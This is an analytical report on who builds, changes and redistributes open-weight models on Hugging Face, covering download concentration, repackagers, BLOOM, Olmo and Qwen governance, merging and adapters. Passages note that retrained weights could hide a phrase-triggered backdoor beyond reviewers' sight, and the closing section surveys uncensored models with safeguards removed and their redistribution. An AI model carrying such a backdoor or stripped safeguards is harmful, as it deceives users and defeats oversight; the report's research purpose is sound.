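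Programming code accounts for 1 per cent of file changes across the 52,227 Hugging Face language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024). Developers often keep the code on GitHub instead. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) compares the two sites and reports that the kinds of change match best in model families where several people work on both. Counts from Hugging Face alone leave out the work done on GitHub, and would leave out people who write a model's training code but never upload its weights.

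### The comparison with open-source software

Osborne and colleagues find that a small fraction of repositories on Hugging Face receives most of the commits, likes and downloads, and conclude that activity there follows the same pattern as open-source development on GitHub. The pattern holds for the totals, but these compare repositories, while the division of labour in the Linux kernel is among people within one project. A site with 300,000 one-person repositories could show the same inequality even if no two people had worked together.

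Most open-source projects also have only one developer, as the paper points out, so a fair test has to compare Hugging Face directly with GitHub. Ye and Zhou did this with 1.44 million model repositories and 1.43 million GitHub repositories. They also examined the 10,000 most popular repositories on each site and linked any two people who had committed to the same repository.

| Measure | GitHub | Hugging Face |
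|---|---|---|
| Median commits per repository | 24 | 2 |
| Mean commits per repository | 1,464 | 10.7 |
| Mean issues or discussions per repository | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Committers linked to at least one other (top 10,000) | 98.4% | 92.0% |
| Average number of other people each is linked to (top 10,000) | 422 | 7.3 |

The first three rows probably exaggerate the difference, because the GitHub sample seems to lean towards successful projects. Its median project had 16 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, whereas most projects on GitHub have few or none.

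The last two rows compare popular models with popular software projects. Only 8 per cent of committers to the most popular models work alone, against 89 per cent of developers overall, so working alone is mainly a feature of the hundreds of thousands of models that attract little attention. But a committer to a popular model shares repositories with about seven other people, compared with more than 400 for a committer to a popular software project.

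In Hugging Face repositories that belong to organisations, Ye and Zhou found that 79.55 per cent of committers were members of the organisation, 19.36 per cent were Hugging Face staff and 1.09 per cent were outsiders. This is the most recent count of committers, but the data predate the paper's publication, and the site had already grown to 1.86 million models during 2025.

Ye and Zhou contrast the 1.09 per cent with an earlier study of company-owned open-source projects, in which outsiders made 56.7 per cent of commits. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts commits. In PyTorch, for instance, Meta's share of commits was far larger than its share of contributors. Still, outsiders accounted for a substantial share of both in PyTorch, whereas they have almost no part in organisations' model repositories.

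Most people who discussed the models on Hugging Face were outsiders, and only 9 per cent belonged to the organisation that had published the model. On GitHub, most of the discussion consists of bug reports (42.7 per cent) and suggestions (28.2 per cent), which a developer can often act on by changing the code. On Hugging Face, the two largest categories are questions about how to use a model (40 per cent) and reports of how well it performed (22.3 per cent).

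Ten practitioners interviewed by Ye and Zhou gave reasons why outsiders rarely contribute to the models themselves. Separate groups can work on separate components of a software project, but not on separate layers of a language model, because the layers depend on one another. Checking an improvement may require repeating a training run, and small differences in hardware or random starting values can change the result. Cost is another obstacle; one interviewee's company had spent more than $500 million in a year, 70 per cent of it on computing. These reasons apply best to training a large model from scratch. Many individuals can retrain a small one, and they usually publish the result under their own names.

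### Family trees of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags on 1.86 million models to link each derivative to its parent, producing a set of family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct derivatives, 5 were retrained versions and 13 were quantizations, which are copies with the weights stored at lower precision. Only two of the retrained versions had derivatives of their own. Uploaders do not always declare a parent model, so the real families are probably larger.

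IBM did not have to approve these 146 models, and a later correction by IBM would not change them. If IBM repaired a fault in Granite's refusal training, the files in its own repository would change, but the owner of each derivative would have to start again from the corrected model or make a separate repair. Neither IBM nor the owner could simply copy the fix across, as the kernel's stable maintainers do, because retraining may have changed values throughout the derivative's weights.

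Information about a model also gets lost from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. In 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the derivative has a different licence from its parent, usually one with fewer restrictions. Many derivatives of Google's Gemma, whose licence forbids certain uses, carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which forbids those uses. Some of these changes may break the terms of the original licence.

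Many people make derivative models. In *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) counted 1,829 authors on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of language models by test scores, where most entries were retrained versions of existing models. The ten most productive authors had made 8 per cent of the models and the top 200 about half. These figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration below 0.01, equivalent to more than 100 authors with equal shares. Authorship is also widely spread in the kernel, but authors there need a maintainer's consent, which the leaderboard authors did not need.

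The leaderboard covers only models whose makers wanted to compete, and some accounts belong to teams. Vake and colleagues also found that most of the repositories were each maintained by a single account, so many people were altering models, but seldom the same one.

### What happens after release

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examines comments and pull requests on 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models received any. Activity on a model lasted about 43 days on average and involved two people. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments peaked soon after release and fell to a low level within about 50 days. The decline was steepest for models with the most participants, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer than unpopular ones.

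People had moved on to newer models but had not left the site. There were more than eight times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, also moved to newer models with each major release. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* describes how language-model developers often publish a new version in a separate repository. This encourages people to switch, since anyone who keeps using the old repository does not get the new weights.

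A model can show little activity without being abandoned. Its publisher can replace the weights without any discussion, and a model that works well may need no changes, like a finished software library. But Choksi and colleagues note that developers have little reason to retrain an old model when they could use the same computing power to produce a better one. If somebody finds a weakness in the old model's safeguards after a year, the developer may well fix it only in the next model, while people continue to download the old one. Hugging Face has no equivalent of the two maintainers who add fixes to older Linux kernels.

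Pull requests from outsiders mostly concern documentation. Geneformer, a model that finds patterns in gene activity, is an exception. One person maintains it for a group of researchers, answers users' questions and receives substantial technical contributions from outside. Its licence has no restrictions on use, its training data are available, and its users are often scientists with the skills to improve it.

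## Hugging Face downloads: companies, individual accounts and repackagers

Hugging Face's own download logs are the best evidence of whose model files people use, since commit histories show only who changes them. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for Hugging Face, analysed the logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Over that period, companies' share of downloads fell by almost half, while individual accounts' share more than doubled. By the end, the account with the most downloads of recent models belonged to a group that converts other developers' models instead of training its own.

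### How the count works

Under the rule of one download per user per day, a test server that fetches the same model fifty times on Monday and once on Tuesday adds two to the total. This removes most repetition by automated programs but still counts people who download a model again on another day. The total does not measure how much a model is used, since a student who never opens the file and a company that serves the model to a million customers from a single download each add one.

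The main figures also leave out downloads of models more than a year old. Otherwise BERT and CLIP, which classify text and images, would still rank high in 2025, because outdated software keeps fetching them. In a later version of the paper, under review at a journal, Longpre and colleagues tested a six-month limit and no limit at all. The six-month limit shows the same pattern more sharply, while removing the limit inflates the share of old models. The later version keeps the headline numbers but replaces "market power" with "usage share" and adds a warning that downloads do not measure revenue or deployment.

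The one-year limit excludes people who download a two-year-old model. This matters for studying safeguards because the older model may have weaknesses that the developer has fixed only in a newer one. The data also leave out any model that its owner or Hugging Face had removed before the researchers collected the data, along with all its past downloads.

To credit a derivative to its original developer instead of its uploader, Longpre and colleagues trace its recorded parent models back until they reach one with no known parent. If a model lists several parents, they follow only the first. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained. Crediting the uploader assigns its downloads to DeepSeek and China. Crediting the original developer assigns them to Meta and the United States if the parent is on record, and otherwise leaves them with the uploader.

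### Companies and individual accounts

For the 2,875 popular models that annotators examined, Longpre and colleagues give the following shares of downloads, in per cent.

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Individual account | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Community group | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| University | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
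| Non-profit | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Three-quarters of the companies' loss came between the first two columns. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and thousands of people began publishing small add-ons that make it draw in a particular style. Individual accounts gained little after 2023 and fell slightly in 2025, when community groups gained most of what the companies further lost. Hugging Face uses that label for what may often be online teams of volunteers.

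The table covers only models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, which together received about half of all downloads. In a ranking based on all 851,000 models in the data, individual accounts have 33.8 per cent of downloads for the year to August 2025, somewhat less than in the table. The figures are shares of a fast-growing total, so companies may well have had more downloads in 2025 than in 2022.

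The table appears to count downloads by uploader, since it treats quantization as a property of the same downloads. If so, downloading a compressed Llama model from someone's personal account lowers the companies' share, even though a company trained the model. The decline therefore reflects who publishes the copies people download more than who builds models from scratch.

### Concentration before and after 2025

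Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90 per cent. In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) began at around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, which must be an error because grouping developers by country can only raise the index.

Concentration then fell as Stable Diffusion and its many add-ons drew in new developers. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20 per cent to more than half, and the HHI dropped most steeply in early 2024. In 2025 concentration began to rise again among models, developers and countries. Longpre and colleagues also track the Gini coefficient, but they calculate it without the roughly one million models with fewer than 200 downloads each. Including those models would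 raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the HHI.

They attribute the recent rise in China's share mainly to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which had 9.6 and 4.6 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025. The two developers account for most of China's share, which passed the US share for the first time.

| Origin of the account | Since June 2020 (%) | Year to August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
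| Individual, no country assigned | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| International or online group | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| China | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| United States | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 0.4 |

China's lead is only 1.3 percentage points, and 57.6 per cent of recent downloads are not assigned to a country. Longpre and colleagues did not look up where individuals live, to protect their privacy. We therefore can't tell from these data whether people in China or in the United States supply more models overall.

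Other sources give China a much larger share. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) puts it at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. *The ATOM Report* puts it at 56 per cent of downloads up to March 2026, or 1.15 of 2.04 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from what each total includes. *The ATOM Report* tracks about 1,500 prominent language models, nearly all from companies and research institutes. Hugging Face does not explain its calculation, but if Longpre and colleagues had left out accounts without a country, their figure for China would have been about 40 per cent, close to Hugging Face's.

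The ten most downloaded accounts had 53.4 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 41.5 per cent for the top ten over the whole period. The HHI is between 0.046 and 0.057 for the recent year and between 0.019 and 0.032 for the whole period, depending on how the accounts below the top ten divide the rest. So concentration by account has risen, though it remains far below its level in 2021.

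This is due more to lmstudio-community, the largest account, than to DeepSeek or Qwen. It had 16.4 per cent of recent downloads, which adds 0.027 to the index, about half of the total. DeepSeek adds 0.009 and Qwen 0.002. The group behind the account repackages models that others have trained, including DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

### What repackagers do

Quantizing a model means rounding its weights so that each takes up less memory. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 20 billion weights needs about 40 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards can hold. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 10 gigabytes. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Rounding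 to 4 bits usually makes the model only slightly less accurate.

Format conversion puts the weights into the file layout that a particular program reads, along with anything else the program needs, such as the settings for splitting text into units. Neither job requires training the model. For a mid-sized model, one person with a good computer can often do both in a few hours.

Three of the ten most downloaded accounts specialise in repackaging models, each for one program. The account lmstudio-community serves LM Studio, an app for running language models on a personal computer. The comfy account serves the image-generation program ComfyUI, and mlx-community serves Apple's MLX. Longpre and colleagues put the three accounts' combined share of recent downloads at over 22 per cent, and the individual figures in their ranking add up to 24.4 per cent.

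Part of the demand for quantized versions comes from the growth in model size. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are therefore still of models small enough to run without quantization, and the need for it comes from a minority of very large ones. Among the popular models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 1.1 per cent in 2023 to 12.2 per cent in 2025.

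Few groups supply such copies, partly because one good copy is enough for everybody who uses the same program, so users have little reason to compare ten versions. A program that suggests models can also send most of its users to the same account. And a repackager converts models from many developers, so it gets some of the downloads for each developer's models, whereas Meta or DeepSeek gets downloads only for its own.

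lmstudio-community remains among the leading developers even when downloads are credited to the original developer, which should remove repackagers from the rankings. Presumably, many of its copies had no recorded parent model, so their downloads were still credited to lmstudio-community.

A repackager who converts a model faithfully preserves its refusal training, apart from any effect of the rounding. If the original developer later repairs that training, people who rely on the repackaged copy get the repair only when somebody converts the new version. Rerunning the conversion is much easier than repairing a retrained derivative. The repackager's role is similar to that of a Linux distributor such as Debian, which packages other people's fixes for its users, except that a model file on someone's computer normally does not update itself. Some accounts convert uncensored models in the same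 way.

### Is an unaffiliated account a volunteer?

Longpre and colleagues label a developer as an individual if no organisation appears to be directly connected with the release. Some of these developers may have an employer that their account doesn't identify, although Hugging Face's survey calls the same group "independent or unaffiliated developers".

The label would probably cover the Stability AI employee whose personal account had as many of the most used models in 2023 as the company's own account. Osborne and colleagues do not say whether the employee made those models before joining the company, in the evenings or as part of the job, so knowing the employer does not show whose work they were.

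Neither their data nor the download logs record whether account owners had a job when they made a model, whether an employer asked for the work or who paid for the computing. Account owners can choose whether to display an organisation on Hugging Face. A small firm may publish through its founder's account, and one person may run several accounts. Community groups are also hard to classify, because their members may include staff of the company whose software they support.

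LWN's statistics for the Linux kernel separate developers known to have no employer from those whose affiliation is unknown, but the Hugging Face figures combine the two groups. Volunteers may therefore account for most of individual accounts' 39 per cent share in 2025, or only a small part of it. The difference matters for safeguards because a company can tell an employee to correct or withdraw a model but has no such authority over a volunteer.

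Downloads from individual accounts are also very unevenly distributed. Over the whole period, two personal accounts together had 10 per cent of all downloads, about a quarter of the total for individuals. One of them had 5.3 per cent of all downloads, from two repositories. The first holds detection models for a Stable Diffusion add-on that finds and redraws faces in pictures. The second is a copy of YOLO-World, an object detector by researchers at Tencent, so its downloads count as an individual's even though the model came from a company. Software probably fetched many of these files without its users choosing the account.

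### Nvidia's repositories and Qwen's downloads

The surveys that Hugging Face published in 2026 all show that a few models receive most of the downloads. According to the spring survey, the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01 per cent of the total, received 49.6 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their 2,875 models, which they chose by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face probably mistook the weekly list of 200 for the whole sample. If so, up to 2,875 models could account for half of all downloads, which is still only about 0.15 per cent of the models on the site.

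*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article by 腾讯科技 about the summer survey, reports that 1.5 per cent of model repositories received 99.2 per cent of downloads, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977. It also reports that 85.6 per cent of the 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier. Lifetime totals cannot fall, so unless Hugging Face lost hundreds of thousands of fairly popular models, the two studies counted downloads differently. The survey therefore can't show whether concentration has kept rising since August 2025.

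Nvidia, the chip maker, leads by number of repositories. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counts more than 600 from Nvidia in a year, including only repositories with at least 500 downloads or 10 likes. With less popular ones included, Nvidia's count passed 1,000 in June 2026. Nvidia supports AI World's research programme, though AI World says the company had no control over the data or conclusions. Hugging Face's spring and summer surveys also put Nvidia at or near the top. Both appeared before Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, as 观察者网's *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026) reports.

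Nvidia is far behind Alibaba's Qwen in downloads. *The ATOM Report* gives Qwen 942.1 million downloads by March 2026 and Nvidia's language models 30.7 million since August 2025. In February 2026, Qwen's models were getting 30.7 million downloads about every six days. Downloads were unusually high that month because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen also had more downloads in December than eight other major developers combined.

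A company that publishes one model in four sizes and three levels of precision can create twelve repositories. Hugging Face's summer survey describes many of the releases from the chip makers Nvidia and AMD as versions tuned to their own chips, which help show what the hardware can do. Each company added more than 200 model repositories in seven months. AMD's very large models were conversions of other developers' work, so its repository count includes much the same kind of work as lmstudio-community's.

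Downloads are concentrated in a few small models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. One Qwen model with 2 billion weights had 206.8 million downloads by May 2026. Small models are cheap to run, and programmers also use them in automatic tests, which may download the files repeatedly.

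*The ATOM Report* counts every such request, which may help explain why it ranks Qwen above DeepSeek while Longpre and colleagues rank DeepSeek first of the two. They give DeepSeek twice Qwen's share for the year to August 2025. In *The ATOM Report*, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, more than twice DeepSeek's total four months later. Qwen has many small models that automatic programs can fetch repeatedly, while DeepSeek is best known for a few very large ones. The periods also differ, since Longpre and colleagues count only models less than a year old and *The ATOM Report* adds up downloads from November 2023.

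DeepSeek does better when use is measured by the amount of text that models process. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on other companies' computers, DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of open-model use in January 2026. Xiaomi, which had released its model the month before, had 27.2 per cent. These users download nothing, so they do not appear in Hugging Face's figures.

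Qwen again leads in derivatives. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the autumn survey, people had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen by the end of November. The spring survey's figure was more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is counted, so here too the total depends on how a derivative is defined.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers report using in scientific papers. This provides a check on download counts because automatic downloads don't affect it. Among papers from 2026 that used a single model family, 44 per cent chose an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of those choices, or 22 per cent of all single-family papers. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 per cent of all single-family papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7 per cent.

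## BLOOM, Olmo and Qwen: who makes the weights

More than a thousand volunteers helped make the language model BLOOM. Staff at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, made Olmo, and Alibaba's employees make Qwen. In each case, one organisation controlled the main training run and decided what to release. Outsiders had a larger role in BLOOM than in the other two models. They chose much of its training text and helped test it, but very few worked on the weights.

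### BLOOM: volunteers and one company

BLOOM began when GENCI, the French public supercomputing agency, granted computing time to a group formed by Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers. The group then opened the project, called BigScience, to others. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds contributed directly to something BigScience released. Osborne and colleagues report over 1,000 volunteers from more than 70 countries and 250 institutions. Many of these volunteers presumably worked on BLOOM as part of a paid job at one of those institutions.

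The volunteers had most influence over the training data. They joined one or more of 30 working groups and identified 252 sources of text, many at events held with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Any three fluent speakers of a language could add it to the model if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and other junk. The final collection covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, though 38 per cent of it came from an existing archive of web pages.

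The main training run took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) at Jean Zay, a French government-funded supercomputer. BigScience then trained the model further on examples of tasks such as translation and answering questions. For an earlier English model, participants had written more than 2,000 templates that turn existing datasets into such examples, and BigScience extended this collection to BLOOM's other languages. This training taught the model to carry out requests but didn't teach it to decline them. BigScience dealt with harmful uses through the model's licence, which places 13 restrictions on its use.

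Le Scao and colleagues list contributors by task, without their employers. Some names appear on several lists.

| Task | People listed |
|---|---|
| Training data | 112 |
| Evaluation and interpretability | 71 |
| Writing prompts | 55 |
| Engineering | 27 |
| Architecture and training objective | 22 |

The model's repository had 18 committers, and the list for training data alone is six times as long. Most of the work on data, prompts and tests went into datasets, code and papers stored elsewhere. Counting commits also leaves out anyone who made decisions without uploading files.

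BLOOM's weights were made largely by Hugging Face. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers from BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM, and 13 other projects. They report that most of Hugging Face's employees took part in BigScience and that between 12 and 45 people worked on it full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. The working groups still made many decisions, which took time. An interviewee from the research group EleutherAI called committees "very inefficient ways to reach consensus".

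### Olmo: one institute that publishes everything

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, in December. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), has 67 authors, and 59 of them list Ai2 as an affiliation, including all 30 core contributors. Sixteen list the University of Washington, 11 of them alongside Ai2. Three list neither institution. Some of these people may have been students or visitors rather than paid staff, but Olmo is clearly the work of Ai2 and a neighbouring university.

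Ai2's funding also comes from a few sources. The Decoder reports that its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, an organisation linked to Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it a combined $152 million for fully open models in August 2025.

At Ai2, small groups tested individual data sources in parallel, and the team then ran central tests to see which mixture produced the best model. Ai2 trained the largest version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, on nearly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at market prices, not counting the research that led up to the run.

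About nine of those days went on post-training, the stage that includes any refusal training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on tasks where each attempt was scored. Ai2 has published the data for all three steps, so an outsider can inspect it, change it and repeat a step. Doing so at full size would be expensive. Nine days on the whole cluster would cost about $440,000 at the price Ettinger and colleagues use, although Ai2 spent part of that time trying different settings.

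Repeating the work takes much less computing with Olmicro, a set of five small models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that the main training of the smallest, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can restart training from an intermediate point. The Olmicro models are base models, which have not had post-training, so they are more useful for studying how training works than as assistants.

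Anyone can inspect Olmo, but only Ai2 decides what goes into the official version. The institute depends heavily on a few people. In 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, whom GeekWire describes as a co-lead of Olmo. The Olmo 3 report lists both as authors. Ai2 has continued to release models since they left, and the published data and code would allow another well-funded group to continue the work if Ai2 stopped.

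### Qwen: finished weights from a company

Alibaba employs the Qwen team, pays for its computing and decides when to release a model. Much less is public about how the team works. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo with Qwen3, the generation before the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, and noted that Alibaba has not revealed the data for Qwen3's main training run and did not release a base model for the 32-billion-weight version. Outsiders who want to change that version's refusals therefore have to start from weights Alibaba has already post-trained, whereas with Olmo they can start from the base model.

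Olmo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3, which implies roughly 35 trillion for Qwen3. Because the two models are about the same size, Alibaba probably used around six times as much computing for its main training run. Few volunteer projects could get that much computing, even with a grant like BLOOM's.

Anyone can test the finished model, as Ai2 did when it compared Qwen3 with Olmo 3.1. Qwen3 scored slightly higher on most of the tests of knowledge and reasoning, while Olmo did better on following instructions. But a model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Researchers can check Olmo for this by searching its training data, whereas only Alibaba can search Qwen's.

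The 14 projects in the interview study did not include Qwen, but they included work at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, where a team builds on Qwen3. An interviewee there said that the team works on an internal system, partly because of China's internet firewall, and copies its changes to GitHub and Hugging Face about once a week, with major updates every two or three months. The public commit history of such a project therefore shows when the company published a change, not when the team made it.

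### Fourteen projects compared

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They found five of the projects in a list of the 250 most downloaded models that met certain conditions. That list contained no community-driven projects, so they added nine more projects from their own knowledge of the field. The sample is therefore useful for showing the different ways people can work together, but it probably makes collaboration look more common than it is. Most projects had only one interviewee. One of the researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects.

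Outsiders contributed most to data, evaluation and software, and least to the weights. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active community members, who built tools for collecting text and checking its quality. The community also gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey on toxic language. But a small internal team trained the foundation's models, and an interviewee doubted that many more people in Poland had the necessary skills. The Aya project, run by the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, had more than 3,000 contributors and covered 101 languages.

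Outsiders contributed least to post-training. Hugging Face let some start-ups test and comment on an unfinished version of its SmolLM model, but most developers did this stage internally. They had commercial reasons for secrecy, and they changed their models so quickly that it was hard to involve anyone else. Refusal training is part of post-training, so outsiders usually had little influence over the refusals in an official release. Linåker and colleagues were also struck by how rarely safety came up in the interviews.

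Developers did share some of the data from this stage. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a post-training dataset that outsiders used for more than 130 models within three months. Outside research can also lead to changes in the official weights. Two researchers traced some strange failures of language models to tokens that had barely appeared in training. Their explanation was easiest to check on models with public training data. Ai2 used the finding to improve its later models, although the researchers had not sent it any weights.

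People gave many reasons for taking part. Speakers of languages that AI companies had neglected wanted models that worked in their languages, and were often the keenest contributors to Aya. BigScience volunteers wanted to learn skills, and some later took the project's code and methods to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Academics gained citations. The National Library of Norway releases whatever it legally can because taxpayers fund it. Companies hoped to attract staff, customers or developers who would build on their products. The organisers have an interest in describing the projects favourably, and the study did not survey contributors who had dropped out.

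Decisions were more centralised than participation. Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five types.

| Type of project | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama, SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | Olmo, Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from funders and partners |
| Several institutions | Germany's OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a grant agreement |
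| Non-profit with volunteers | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik, Aya | A core team on critical matters, the community on much else |
| Company with volunteers | BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the final say |

Volunteers gained real influence in the last two types, but mostly over data, side projects and tools. EleutherAI sometimes lets a volunteer run a project when its staff are too busy. But its interviewee said the core team "are the decision makers" for its two main software libraries, which thousands of people rely on.

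### Why a change to weights is hard to accept

A maintainer cannot read a new set of weights the way they can a code patch. Weights are also harder than code to test and to combine with other people's contributions.

Further training of the larger Olmo 3 model can change any of its 32 billion weights. A list of the differences would be about as long as the model, and reviewers could not tell from it that the model had learned, for example, to give a wrong answer when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Jia Tan had to hide the xz backdoor from people who could read the surrounding code, but someone who contributed altered weights would not face comparable scrutiny.

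The maintainer would therefore have to rely on tests. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones or do worse at mathematics, so each proposal needs a broad set of tests. Small differences in scores can be due to chance. Ettinger and colleagues had to combine related tests, add questions to some and drop others before they could make reliable decisions from small trial models.

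Experiments also take a lot of computing. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final training run caused only about 37 per cent of the project's carbon emissions from computing, with the rest coming from other work such as trial runs and evaluation. A developer that accepted proposals from hundreds of outsiders would have to pay to test each one or trust the outsiders' own results.

Combining contributions is perhaps the hardest part. Git can usually merge two patches automatically if they change different lines of a program, and it reports a conflict if they change the same line. Two people who retrain a model may both change nearly every weight, and there is no equivalent warning when their changes conflict.

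Suppose a very small model multiplies two weights, both equal to 1, and its output should be 2. One contributor doubles the first weight and another doubles the second. Either change alone corrects the output, but together they make it 4. With billions of weights, two good repairs can produce a bad model in ways that nobody can predict by looking at the repairs.

### Merged models and shared adapters

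Combining weights is sometimes possible, however. The method is called model merging. If *W₀* is the original set of weights, and *W₁* and *W₂* are two retrained versions, the merged model is

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

The numbers *a* and *b* control how much of each change to keep. Setting both to 1 adds the changes in full, which gave 4 in the small example. Setting both to ½ takes the average, so each weight becomes 1.5 and the output is 2.25, which is much closer to the right answer but slightly worse than either change alone. In practice, merging often works well if both versions started from the same model and stayed close to it, and the merged model can even be better than either version.

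Ai2 used merging for the official weights of Olmo 3. Late in the training of the 32-billion-weight model, the team did two runs side by side, each on 512 GPUs and 100 billion tokens. It then merged the results and tested them before choosing which weights to keep. The stage took about a day and a half. This is good evidence that people can improve a large model in parallel and combine the results afterwards.

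But both runs belonged to one team, which chose the data, knew how each version had been trained and could pay for the tests. An outsider's version would lack most of these advantages. It would also go out of date, because once the developer trains the official model further, a contribution based on the earlier weights may no longer fit, and the contributor may have to repeat the training. Merging makes contributions easier to combine, but it doesn't make the weights easier to interpret, and each merged model still needs testing.

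Adapters avoid some of these difficulties. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights. Two tables measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. The user's software multiplies the thin tables together and adds the result to the original table.

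This makes an adapter more like a patch. It is small enough to share easily, its author is clear, and a user can remove it without damaging the model. Many of the add-ons published for Stable Diffusion are adapters, so thousands of people can contribute changes to one model. But an adapter's numbers are as unreadable as any other weights, and two adapters can interfere with each other as two retrained models can.

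Contributors can also publish adapters without the original developer's permission. Someone could train one to improve a model's refusals, but the official weights would stay the same until the developer merged the adapter into them or made its own repair.

A project can also accept changes to the recipe instead of the weights. Linåker and colleagues describe Marin, a project that develops models in public on GitHub, where participants propose code changes and review one another's work as in ordinary software. A reviewer can read a new filter for the training data or a new set of example refusals, and a trial on a small model can give an early indication of its effect. For Olmicro, Ai2 used the scores of the four smaller models to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points out of 100. Such forecasts may be less reliable for refusals than for general ability. Somebody must also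 pay for the full training run before the change reaches the official weights.

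## Models with safeguards removed: who produces and who redistributes them

People who remove a model's safeguards upload the result as a new model, and other accounts then compress and republish it. The AI security company 10a Labs found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that by March 2026 more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face had published uncensored models, but three accounts had published half of the compressed copies.

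### How 10a Labs found the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions suggest that they are uncensored, because testing every model would take too long. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also collected everything published by 15 accounts it knew to be prolific. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 repositories. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted them and rejected 5,367 as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful training datasets.

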